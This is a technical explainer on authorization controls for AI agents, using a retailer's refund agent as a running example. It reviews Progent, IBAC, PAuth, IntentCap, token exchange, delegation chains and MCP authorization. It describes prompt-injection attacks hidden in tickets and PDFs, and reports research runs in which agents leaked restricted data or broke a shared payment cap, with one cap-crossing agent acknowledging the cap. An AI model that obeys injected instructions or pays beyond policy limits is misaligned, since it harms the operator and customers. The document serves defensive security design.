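A list of permitted tools does not limit how the agent uses them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a model picks the tools for a task before the agent starts. Compared with rules that also checked the values in each call, it let through more attacks and caused the agent to fail more legitimate tasks. The defence could only remove a tool or allow every use of it.

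The list can also become more permissive without anyone editing it. Surapani and colleagues point out that if a supplier changes what a tool does, the agent can do more even if the operator deploys no new code. They recommend approving a tool again whenever it changes.

### Permissions granted for a limited time

An agent can hold a role only while a task needs it, as with Microsoft's temporary roles. Surapani and colleagues suggest separating two credentials. The agent's start-up credential proves only which agent is running, and the system issues the second after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested action. Someone who steals the start-up credential then can't use it to issue refunds.

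The refund permission is still active when the agent reads the hidden instruction in the ticket. Granting the permission after the agent has read the ticket would help little, because the instruction stays in the model's input. An agent that makes one call per second could issue 600 refunds before a ten-minute permission expires.

The permission also has to end reliably. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* describes a design in which the application deletes a task's permissions when the task finishes, and warns that they persist if the deletion fails. An automatic expiry time would still end them. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry time becomes permanent in practice.

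Short-lived permissions suit recurring jobs less well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day and would need the same permission again each time. The retailer could reasonably let its nightly complaint-summary job keep a permanent read-only role.

### Why a permission checked at start-up goes stale

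Suppose a support employee opens the staff console at 9 a.m. The console confirms that she may approve refunds of up to $200 and gives the agent a token that lasts all day. At 11 a.m. she transfers to a warehouse job, and an administrator removes her refund rights. If nothing checks those rights again, the agent can still issue refunds in her name that afternoon.

The order can also change, for example if a colleague refunds it at ten. Surapani and colleagues add that a token can outlive its task, and that a call valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. Palindrome Technologies' *Five Eyes Aligned Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Services* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list static or cached authorization decisions among the design risks of agents.

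The remedy is to check current permissions on every call. Microsoft recommends that each downstream service make this check itself instead of trusting the software that runs the agent. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a control system for enterprise agents that rechecks the current policy just before it sends a request.

Even then, a short gap remains, because the check establishes only that the agent may send the request, not that the receiving system will accept or complete it. Two agents could each confirm that an order has not been refunded and then both refund it. To prevent this, the payment service has to check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single step.

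### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway can examine the values in a call as well as the tool's name. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version that evaluates calls outside the agent's code, so manipulating the model doesn't change the rules. Amazon made it generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

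One of Amazon's examples is close to the retailer's case. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule, written in Amazon's policy language Cedar, that allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is under $500. AWS's *Policy Integration* shows that a refund call may contain an order number, an amount and a reason, such as a defective product. The rule doesn't check the order number or the reason, so it would allow John to issue a $450 refund on any order, whether or not the product was defective.

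The retailer can write stricter rules that have its gateway look up the order, confirm that it belongs to the customer, and compare the refund with the price paid. But a support employee is allowed to refund any customer's order, so the hidden instruction could still cause a $200 refund on the wrong order. Zhu and Wang distinguish between whether standing policy permits a call and whether the current request justifies it. A gateway with only standing rules can't check whether the request justifies the call.

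Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put a check and find a recurring trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check at the database or payment service is hard to bypass, but often the only information available there is whose credential was received. A gateway falls in between, and it covers only the calls that pass through it. The retailer should therefore keep the payment credentials in the gateway, so that the agent cannot use them by another route.

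### Combining standing rules with rules for one task

Two systems combine rules that hold across all tasks with temporary rules for each request. In Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, both kinds of rule are conditions on a tool's name and inputs. A rule for the retailer might allow a refund when the order is 4417 and the amount is at most $30. Progent applies prohibitions before permissions and refuses any call that no rule allows. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent why so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

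The operator writes the standing rules by hand, and a task's own rules can't undo their prohibitions. For each task, a language model writes further rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold, to check whether a proposed policy change only narrows the agent's permissions. Changes that do so take effect automatically, and all others need approval. Hidden text might lead the model to propose a wider policy, but that policy takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

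Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every proposed expansion approved. When a person reviewed the policies and expansions, no attack succeeded. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resists such attacks better, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, or one that affects only what the agent writes.

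IBAC (intent-based access control) authorizes an action by checking for a relationship, such as "this employee handles this order". *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) traces this kind of check to Google's Zanzibar system, which stores permissions as a graph of relationships between people and resources. *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, a post from the IBAC project, explains that IBAC adds relationships for each request. If a user asks the agent to email Bob a report, the agent is allowed to read that report and write to Bob's address. The model that interprets the request sees only the user's message and address book, so a malicious document can't influence the permissions. Standing prohibitions override any permissions granted for a request.

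The project tested IBAC on AgentDojo tasks in two modes. Strict mode, which grants only what the user explicitly asked for, blocked all 240 attacks but completed only 33.3% of tasks without human help. Permissive mode, which also grants reasonable implied steps, completed 65.8% but let three attacks through, all because it had granted broad permissions such as emailing anyone. In one blocked attack, the agent followed the planted instruction and tried ten times to create a calendar event. IBAC blocked every attempt, and the agent eventually answered the user's question.

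Relationship-based checks can allow the wrong calls when an agent works on several tasks at once. Auth0's sample code links each task to an agent, a user and the permitted tools, but the check before a call tests only whether the agent may use the tool. An agent working on two tasks could therefore use a tool on one task that is permitted only for the other. The retailer's agent talks to many customers at the same time, so each check has to specify both the task and the agent.

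### PAuth

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and derive the exact call from the user's task. They do this because OAuth scopes cover a kind of action but not its amount or recipient. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers, so a manipulated agent could use the same token to send $5,000 to someone else.

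Narrower scopes don't solve the problem. A newer OAuth extension lets a permission include specific values, but whoever grants the permission has to know those values at the time. If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

Under PAuth, each server works out for itself which calls the task implies:

1. The user reviews and signs the task. The agent's software sends the signed text to the servers, and any later change to the text would invalidate the signature.
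2. A language model on each server translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the restrictions after two retries, the server authorises nothing.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the server's own call. Sharma and colleagues call this part a natural-language slice. The server uses it as a specification and never runs the program.
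4. Each server that returns a value puts it in an envelope, a signed record of the value and the calculation that produced it.
5. A server that receives a call verifies the signatures, recalculates each value and compares the results with the call. If they match, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the server asks the user.

For the Citi task, Chase expects a transfer from the user's account to Citi, where

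amount = Citi balance ÷ 4.

If Citi's signed envelope shows a balance of $400, Chase authorises only a payment of $100 to the specified recipient. The agent can't get $101 authorised by claiming a balance of $404, because it can't produce Citi's signature. If the user had added "only if the balance is over $1,000", that condition would be part of the slice, and Chase would authorise no payment.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a benchmark they built by extending AgentDojo. The benchmark has 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls that change an amount or recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. The results were the same whether the tools ran inside AgentDojo or as separate servers for OpenClaw.

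The perfect score for legitimate tasks depends on rewording the tasks. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary" channels, with the details in someone's message. The reworded version gave her name, email address and two channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interruption, and the other 29 led to a question for the user.

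The server also prompts the user about each "blocked" call, and the user could still approve it. The researchers wrote the 634 calls in advance to deviate from known tasks, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who try to corrupt the translation. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks by hand and found them correct, but they acknowledge that the tasks were favourable and that errors may occur on harder ones. They expect most errors to block legitimate calls, since a wrong rule would rarely happen to match an attacker's call.

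PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully, that each server's model can interpret it correctly, and that each server reports its own data truthfully. The user's review matters more when the agent rewords the task. For example, if the user asks the agent to write to "the third address in my contacts file", the agent can look up the address, insert it into the task and highlight it for approval. If an attacker has edited the file, the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

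Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody can inject instructions into the translating model because it has no access to outside data. But the model reads tool descriptions from all connected servers, and a malicious supplier could hide instructions in them.

PAuth also seems better suited to payments than to correspondence. A server can't predict the text a language model will write, so PAuth treats that text as a value that never matches. Most replies the retailer's agent writes would therefore need someone's approval.

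### IntentCap

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) focuses on where each part of a call came from. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository, but hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools wouldn't help, because the agent needs to post a report. The same error can happen without an attacker if the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

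Their system, IntentCap, recognises four sources and lets each one fill only certain fields. Applied to a refund that a support employee has requested, the division might look like this:

| Source | What it may supply | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, chosen items, destinations and approvals | Order 4417, $30 |
| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Look up the order, pay the refund, write a reply |
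| Tool definitions | The inputs a tool accepts and the credentials it uses | An order number and an amount |
| Tool results, documents and other content read during the task | Observed values | Order details to mention in the reply |

A language model combines these fields into a proposed grant for one operation. A checker that contains no language model then decides whether to accept it. For a field that belongs to the user, the checker requires a matching passage in the user's request. A grant can only narrow what the user authorised. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second agent gets even less authority. Each grant has a budget and an expiry. In the PDF example, the grant covers one report and ends after the first use.

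IntentCap identifies the source of text by its position in the conversation. It treats user messages as the user's request and tool responses as content read during the task. If the user pastes a document into a message, the document's origin is unclear, so IntentCap doesn't let the pasted text supply destinations or approvals.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. In another test, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions and passed 2,554 of the 2,556 applicable checks against known correct answers. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging two of the sources caused error rates of 43% to 50% in the pairs they tested.

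The errors from merging are partly expected, since a checker can't enforce rules about sources it can't tell apart. But the results suggest that most attacks in these benchmarks involve a value from the wrong source, so the source is worth tracking. The tests replayed recorded events, so they don't show how IntentCap would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks on the source labels, end-to-end attack success and the delay for future work.

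### The $30 refund

In the earlier example, a customer wants $30 back on an $80 order. The support employee selects order 4417 on a form and enters $30, and the agent handles the refund and the reply. The refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and it always refunds the original card, so the agent cannot choose the card.

With PAuth, the payment service would expect one call, a $30 refund on order 4417. With IntentCap, the order and the amount would have to match the employee's form. The table compares both with a gateway that only limits each of the employee's refunds to $200:

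| Call | Gateway with a $200 limit | PAuth | IntentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 on order 4417 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| $80 on order 4417, as the ticket demands | Allows | Asks the employee | Refuses |
| $30 on a stranger's order | Allows | Asks the employee | Refuses |
| A second $30 on order 4417 | Allows | Depends on the payment service's protection against repeated calls | Refuses, because the grant has ended |
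| $250 on a $300 order, as the employee entered | Refuses | Allows | Allows, unless a separate policy sets a limit |

The last row shows why the retailer still needs standing limits. PAuth checks whether a call follows from the task, and the call in that row does, even though the employee may approve only $200. Sharma and colleagues describe PAuth as a complement to access control, which sets limits that apply regardless of the task.

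Those limits matter even more when the request comes from a customer. If a customer writes "refund $50 on my order", a $50 refund matches her request, but the request doesn't establish that the retailer owes her the money. The payment service still has to apply the purpose statement's rules on ownership, price and the $50 cap.

If the employee typed "deal with this ticket" instead of using the form, PAuth would prompt her about the refund, because the amount would come from the customer's text. The retailer may not need signed envelopes for its own systems, since the payment service can query the order database directly. The envelopes would be more useful if another company paid the retailer's refunds.

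### What the checks cost

The most visible drawback of these limits is that they stop legitimate work. IBAC's strict mode left two-thirds of tasks unfinished without human help, and PAuth interrupted 29% of tasks in their original wording. The IBAC project estimates that about 80% of tasks would finish in strict mode once users approved the missing steps. Auth0 describes the underlying difficulty. A user who asks the agent to schedule a meeting may then ask it to send the agenda. A narrow permission won't cover the second request, while a broad one brings back the excess access that the check was meant to remove.

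Each interruption also takes up someone's attention. If the retailer handled 1,000 tickets a day and 29% led to a question, its employees would have 290 extra decisions to make each day. That many requests can produce the unread approvals that Bhatia and Neuman warn about, a problem known as approval fatigue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations that users click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Surapani and colleagues add that frequent requests encourage people to choose broad "remember my approval" options, which restore the permanent access that the limits removed.

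Automatic checks can reduce how often an agent must ask for approval. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. PAuth replaces separate approvals for each call with one review of the task, and 44 of its 100 tasks involved at least three calls.

The remaining questions should be specific. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the action, its values and the content that influenced it, and letting the person narrow or edit the request. The retailer's console could show that the agent is requesting an $80 refund, that the employee entered $30, and that the higher figure came from the customer's ticket. An employee is much more likely to catch the problem from these details than from a prompt to allow a refund. For agents that run in the background, Auth0 suggests sending the question to the person's phone and making the agent wait for an answer.

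Delay depends mostly on whether a check uses a language model. IBAC takes about 5.5 seconds to interpret a request, but only about 9 milliseconds to check each call afterwards. A customer in a chat window might notice the wait, but it wouldn't affect a nightly job. PAuth's translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each server, depending on the model. At 10,000 tasks a day, that comes to $20 to $380 a day per server.

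Someone also has to write the standing rules and keep them correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviews an earlier version of Progent and concludes that writing its policies by hand is still error-prone, even with tools that check them. Amazon's own example contains a small error, because the stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less but the rule allows only refunds under $500. Amazon's product can translate rules from plain English, but a person still has to compare the result with what the company intended. For its $50 limit, the retailer should try refunds of $49.99, $50 and $50.01 before relying on the rule.

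## Carrying the requester's identity and limits through other agents and APIs

In the $30 refund example, the payment service or its gateway could identify the employee who made the request. That information is easily lost when one agent asks another to act. Suppose the retailer moves refund payments to its finance agent, which already pays suppliers. The support agent asks the finance agent to refund order 4417, and the finance agent calls the payment service with its own credentials, which allow much larger payments than any refund. Unless the call also identifies the person who made the request, the payment service can't apply the employee's $200 limit or a customer's $50 limit.

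### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

The finance agent can identify itself to the payment service in three ways. With a shared service account, all its calls look the same, no matter who started them. With impersonation, it presents a token that identifies it as the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard, explains that a system receiving such a token is in effect dealing with the employee. With delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the token names both the agent and the person it represents.

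| | Shared service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the payment service sees | The finance agent | The employee | The employee and the agents acting for her |
| Can it apply the employee's $200 limit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it apply a separate limit to the agent? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What its log shows | The finance agent paid | The employee paid | The finance agent paid on the employee's behalf |

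*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. When an agent impersonates a user, services often log its calls as the user's own actions, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. The retailer also couldn't block a faulty agent at the payment service without blocking the employee.

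In practice, impersonation often gives the agent all of the user's permissions, which is a common objection to it. But Jones allows an impersonation token to be narrow, short-lived or valid for a single use. The loss of accountability is harder to fix, because impersonation leaves out the agent's name.

### What a delegated token contains

A delegated token is usually a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. For the $30 refund, the token that reaches the payment service might contain these:

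| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The person whose authority the agent is using | The support employee |
| `act` (actor) | The agent acting now | The finance agent |
| `act` inside `act` | The agent that acted before it | The support agent |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | The payment service |
| `scope` | The permitted kind of operation | Issue refunds |
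| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops working | One minute after issue |

The new token allows only refunds, whereas the employee's original token might also have allowed her to read orders and send replies. The new token still doesn't limit the agent to $30 on order 4417, so the retailer has to add the amount and order number to the token or have the payment service compare the call with the employee's form.

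Token exchange produces these fields in several steps:

1. The employee signs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token that names her.
2. The support agent sends the server this token and a token that identifies the agent itself. It asks for a new token that the finance agent will accept, with permission only for refunds.
3. The server validates both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this agent act for this employee. If so, it issues a token with the employee as subject and the support agent as actor.
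4. The finance agent exchanges that token for one that the payment service will accept. The server names the finance agent as the current actor and moves the support agent to the nested field.
5. The payment service verifies the signature, audience and expiry, then applies the employee's limit.

The standard lets the authorization server decide whether to name both parties in the new token, so the retailer has to configure that. The server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Otherwise, as Jones warns, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

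Each request should also name only one target service. If an agent asks for read and write permission at two services, the standard treats this as a request for both permissions at both services, even if the agent only needs to read from one and write to the other.

### Red Hat's demonstration

In May 2026 the software company Red Hat described a working demonstration in which agents summarise and review company documents. It applies the intersection rule along the whole chain. If E is what the user may access and G₁ to Gₙ are the permissions of the agents in the chain, then

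allowed = E ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ.

One user, Alice, may read engineering and finance documents. She asks an agent with access to the same two departments for a summary, and that agent asks a reviewing agent for a second opinion. The reviewer may read engineering and administrative documents. Engineering is the only department all three can access, so the reviewer can open only engineering documents for this request. If it acted on its own authority, Alice could obtain administrative documents through it.

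This rule suits agents that all do the same kind of work, such as reading documents. It needs adjusting when an agent calls a specialist for work it can't do itself. The retailer's support agent no longer has permission to make payments, so a strict intersection of permissions would block every refund. The retailer therefore has to record that the support agent may trigger refunds, even though it can't pay them itself.

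In Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), a proxy in front of the agent service intercepts each request and performs the token exchange, so the service's developers don't have to write that code. Every service has a certificate, renewed hourly, that proves which service is calling. The document service checks both the certificate and the token, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. A compromised service can't forge a token, but it could still misuse the ones it receives.

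The demonstration, which is not a supported product, departs from the standard in two ways. It puts the agent in the subject field and the user in the actor field, the reverse of the usual order. It also uses every actor in the chain to decide access, whereas the standard includes earlier actors only as information. In the token for Alice's second opinion, her name is in the innermost field. Another company's service that followed the standard would ignore that field when deciding access and might release documents that Alice is not allowed to read.

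Red Hat also refuses any agent request that has no user behind it, so the retailer's nightly complaint summary would need its own identity.

Some older services can't read delegated tokens. South suggests a gateway that exchanges the token for the API key such a service expects, and Red Hat's *The last mile* describes one. The older service then receives only the gateway's credentials, as it would with a shared service account, so the gateway has to apply the user's limits before it forwards the call.

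### When several people see the answer

Even if a token correctly names the requester, an agent can expose restricted data when other people read its answer. In South's example, a chief financial officer has an agent answer questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries because the officer is allowed to, and it could post them to the whole group. South found no popular protocol that limits an agent to what everyone in a group may see.

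The retailer faces this problem whenever an employee asks the agent to write to a customer. The employee may read any order, but the customer may read only her own. Before the agent sends the message, the retailer should check that both the employee and the customer are allowed to read everything in it.

### What happens when the permissions don't travel

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame tested whether models compensate for missing information about the requester. They built simulated company workflows and ran each one on ten models.

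In the delegation test, an employee with few permissions asks an assistant an ordinary planning question that doesn't request private data. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security. The specialist can open a full record, including fields the employee isn't allowed to see. It writes an answer, which the assistant relays to the employee.

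Ma and colleagues made this set-up deliberately vulnerable. The assistant passed on the question without the employee's permissions, and the database returned every field. The specialist's instructions were to trust the assistant and give complete answers. However, the specialist could question the assistant at any time, and the reply would include the employee's verified identity and the fields she was allowed to see.

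Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs (78%). The count for each model ranged from one of nine runs to all nine, and four models were at nine. Specialists used the question channel in six runs, always after opening the record and only to ask about business details, such as which fiscal year applied. None asked what the employee was allowed to see.

The assistant was no safeguard either. Specialists disclosed restricted information in 73 runs, and the assistant passed it on in 70 of them.

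The HR specialist agents never revealed anyone's pay in 30 runs, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of them. They seem to have withheld what looked most sensitive, which is less reliable than using the employee's permissions to decide what to share.

The figure of 70 comes from a language model that judged the answers and had to quote its evidence. A search for exact protected strings found only 32 disclosures, because the agents often paraphrased. A retailer that relied on an exact-match filter would miss many leaks.

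Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the employee's verified permissions travelled with the question. In 20 new runs on one model, no restricted information reached the employee, and the assistant still answered every time. With only 20 runs, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 14%. The check on usefulness was also weak, since an answer passed if it contained at least one relevant keyword. Even so, the change removed a very common failure without retraining the model.

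The researchers removed the usual protections, so the 78% rate doesn't predict how often a typical company's agents leak data. The result does show that an operator shouldn't expect a specialist agent to ask about permissions on its own. The retailer's payment service should therefore refuse any refund request without a verified requester, even if the finance agent's credentials would allow the payment.

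### Why limits on each agent don't limit the company

Carrying the requester's identity doesn't solve every problem with chains. In another of the *EAIR* tests, a customer contacts five service agents in one quarter. Each agent is responsible for a different area, such as billing or customer retention, and may pay the customer up to $20 without approval, but the company allows no more than $40 per customer per quarter. The customer, played by another model, seeks compensation without mentioning earlier payments.

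The agents broke the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%) through payments that were each within the $20 limit. In one run, three payments had already totaled $40. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then saw the new total of $50 and paid $15.

The agents broke the cap more often under strong pressure to meet performance targets (26 of 30 runs) than under mild pressure (21 of 30), but pressure wasn't the main cause. They also had reasons to pay in both conditions, because larger payments raised their customer-satisfaction scores and checking the payment history used up time.

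The $40 cap appeared only in an employee handbook that the agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. The total exceeded the cap in 48 runs, including one with an oversized payment. In 33 of these, the agent that crossed the cap could already see how much the customer had received. Only six of those agents had searched the policy, and only one acknowledged the cap.

The arithmetic would be the same with perfect delegated tokens. Each token could correctly authorise $20, and five of them would authorise $100. If C is the company's cap, S the amount already paid and p the new payment, the payment service has to check that

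S + p ≤ C

before every payment, whichever agent requests it. When Ma and colleagues repaired this workflow and ran it 20 more times on one model, every quarterly total stayed within $40. A fresh audit still reported other possible problems in nine of those runs.

The retailer's $50 cap on an order has to apply to the combined total of store credit from the support agent and card refunds from the finance agent. The retailer therefore has to keep one record per order of every agent's payments.

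### What current frameworks and protocols provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examine how much of this protection comes with the software companies use to build agents. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an injected instruction that gives the agent more permissions, and a compromised agent further down the chain.

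They derive eight requirements from these threats and check three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), the Model Context Protocol and eight other standards against them. The table lists the standards they judge to meet each requirement fully. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting its issuer. SPIFFE gives each service a certificate, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to its rightful holder.

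| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP | Other standards that meet it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every step to a person's grant | No | Partly | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Only narrow authority at each handover | No | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | No | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE |
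| Replace keys automatically | No | Disputed | SPIFFE |
| Pass on revocations promptly | No | Disputed | None |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | No | Disputed | None |
| Decide access outside the model | No | Partly | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

"Disputed" marks the entries on which the paper's tables contradict each other. One table gives MCP partial credit for revocation and replacing keys but none for logging, and another does the reverse.

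Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, and its out-of-scope calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they only inspected the code, and for MCP they only read the specification. The results describe default settings, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. Developers can add the missing controls, but only if they know the defaults lack them.

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts exist but that nobody has combined them into a standard for agents that delegate to each other. Their own table suggests a larger gap, since no standard in it fully provides quick revocation or a complete log.

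They also built a small broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. It blocked all four threats and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it.

Most of that contrast follows from the design of the simulation. The agent's credential covered every action in the environment without the broker, and only the assigned task with it. The simulation used no live model, and the researchers haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The timing result is more useful to an operator. A check took about 2.6 millionths of a second, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. But the broker, like a gateway with only standing rules, can't prevent misuse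 within a token's limits.

### Stopping a chain that is already running

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to refund a $10 shipping fee on each of 300 late orders, and the support agent passes the list of orders to the finance agent. After 40 refunds, she notices that the list includes orders that arrived on time, and she stops the support agent. The finance agent still has the list and a valid token, so it keeps issuing refunds.

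Cancelling the employee's original token may not cancel the tokens issued in exchange for it. According to Jones, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and passing on a cancellation is optional. The finance agent could keep exchanging the token it received from the support agent until that token expired. The standard doesn't require a new token to expire before the one it came from, so the retailer should add that rule.

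South calls revocation along a chain largely unsolved. The difficulty depends partly on who issues the tokens. If every agent must get its token from a central server, the server can refuse to issue more, though each request adds some delay. With Macaroons or Biscuit, an agent can create a narrower token by itself and pass it on. This is faster and works across companies, but the original issuer may have no record of which tokens exist.

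*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes keeping the delegation in a central record instead of fixing it in a token. The record links the employee to the support agent and the support agent to the finance agent, and the system follows these links on every request. If the employee removes the first link, the finance agent's next request fails. The retailer already needs to check current permissions on each call, so this method fits well within its own systems.

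Where revocation might arrive late, the retailer can limit the damage in advance by using credentials that work for a fixed number of operations, as South suggests. If a token allows n refunds of at most m dollars each, the finance agent can pay no more than n × m dollars with it after the employee stops the task. A token for 25 refunds of $10 would limit the loss to $250, whereas refunding all 260 orders left on the list would cost $2,600. The finance agent would need a new token for each batch of 25, which gives the server regular chances to refuse.

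Cancelling an agent's tokens also doesn't remove its identity. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its place on other systems' access lists, and could use them to obtain new tokens. The operator should delete the identity at the company's identity provider and notify every connected system. Standards such as the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework support sending these notices, but they work only if the receiving systems support them.

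The retailer can do all this only for agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems under one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An operator has less control in each successive type. If the support agent asks the delivery company's agent to send a replacement kettle, the retailer can cancel its own token, but it can't stop the other company's agent. The retailer needs a contract that sets how quickly the delivery company must act on a cancellation.

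### Where the standards stand

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised on 28 July 2026, sets optional rules for connections over the web and advises against using the same process for tools that run locally alongside the agent. WorkOS describes this revision as current in September 2026.

When an agent and a server do use the rules, the agent must name the target server in its token request, and Model Context Protocol servers must check that each token was meant for them. If the finance agent forwards the token it received to a payment server, that server should therefore reject it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that the server also applies its own local policy. The retailer could put its refund limits in that policy.

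South warned in 2025 that letting any agent or other program register itself with a server creates large numbers of clients that nobody can trace to a developer or company. According to WorkOS, the July revision also discourages this method in favor of one in which the program publishes a description of itself at a web address.

Another clarification is that an agent that needs more permissions partway through a long task should request them together with those it asked for earlier, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This avoids interruptions, but the agent's authority grows as the task continues. For example, an agent that starts by reading orders and later needs to issue refunds would have both permissions in one token. The retailer may prefer to give the refund permission to a separate agent or tool.

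Companies often don't follow even the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The survey team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

MCP covers the connection between an agent and a tool server, but a request can pass through other services and agents after that. South noted in 2025 that MCP had no standard way for the tool server to identify itself to the service behind it. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, described authentication but did not specify how to limit what agents further down the chain may do.

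Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, address the delegation record. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path. They propose six formats, some of which reveal only part of the chain to the receiving system. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, seeks a consistent way to describe an agent that acts for someone across organisations.

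Both are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after about six months unless someone renews them. For now, the retailer can choose one token format for its own agents. Before it accepts delegated tokens from the delivery company, the two companies have to agree on which field identifies the person, which identifies the agent, and whether earlier agents in the chain affect the decision.

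## Keeping limits consistent across clouds, devices and outside apps

The retailer has a similar problem inside its own systems, where it must write the same limit in several policy languages. Suppose its support agent runs in Amazon's cloud, its employees sign in through Microsoft, its order history is in Google's cloud, and some older orders are in a sales application hosted by another company. The purpose statement is a single document, but each system has its own policies and can test different facts about a call.

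One rule in that document lets the agent read this customer's orders while it works on this ticket. A complete check needs five facts: which agent is calling, which employee asked, what operation the agent is attempting, which customer's orders it is trying to access, and whether the ticket is still open.

### One rule in four systems

AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a rule on Amazon's gateway can use the tool's name, fields from the caller's login token, and the inputs to the tool. Adapting the samples in AWS's *Common policy patterns*, the retailer could write:

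```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"OrderAPI___read_orders",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<support gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer") &&
  principal.getTag("customer") == context.input.customer
};
```

This rule allows the call only if the customer number in the call matches the one in the token. An employee's ordinary token has no customer number, so the retailer's login system would have to issue a new token for each ticket. The rule can't check whether the ticket is open, and the closest substitute is a token that expires after a few minutes. The rule also can't look up who owns an order, so if the tool accepted order numbers, it would have to check ownership itself.

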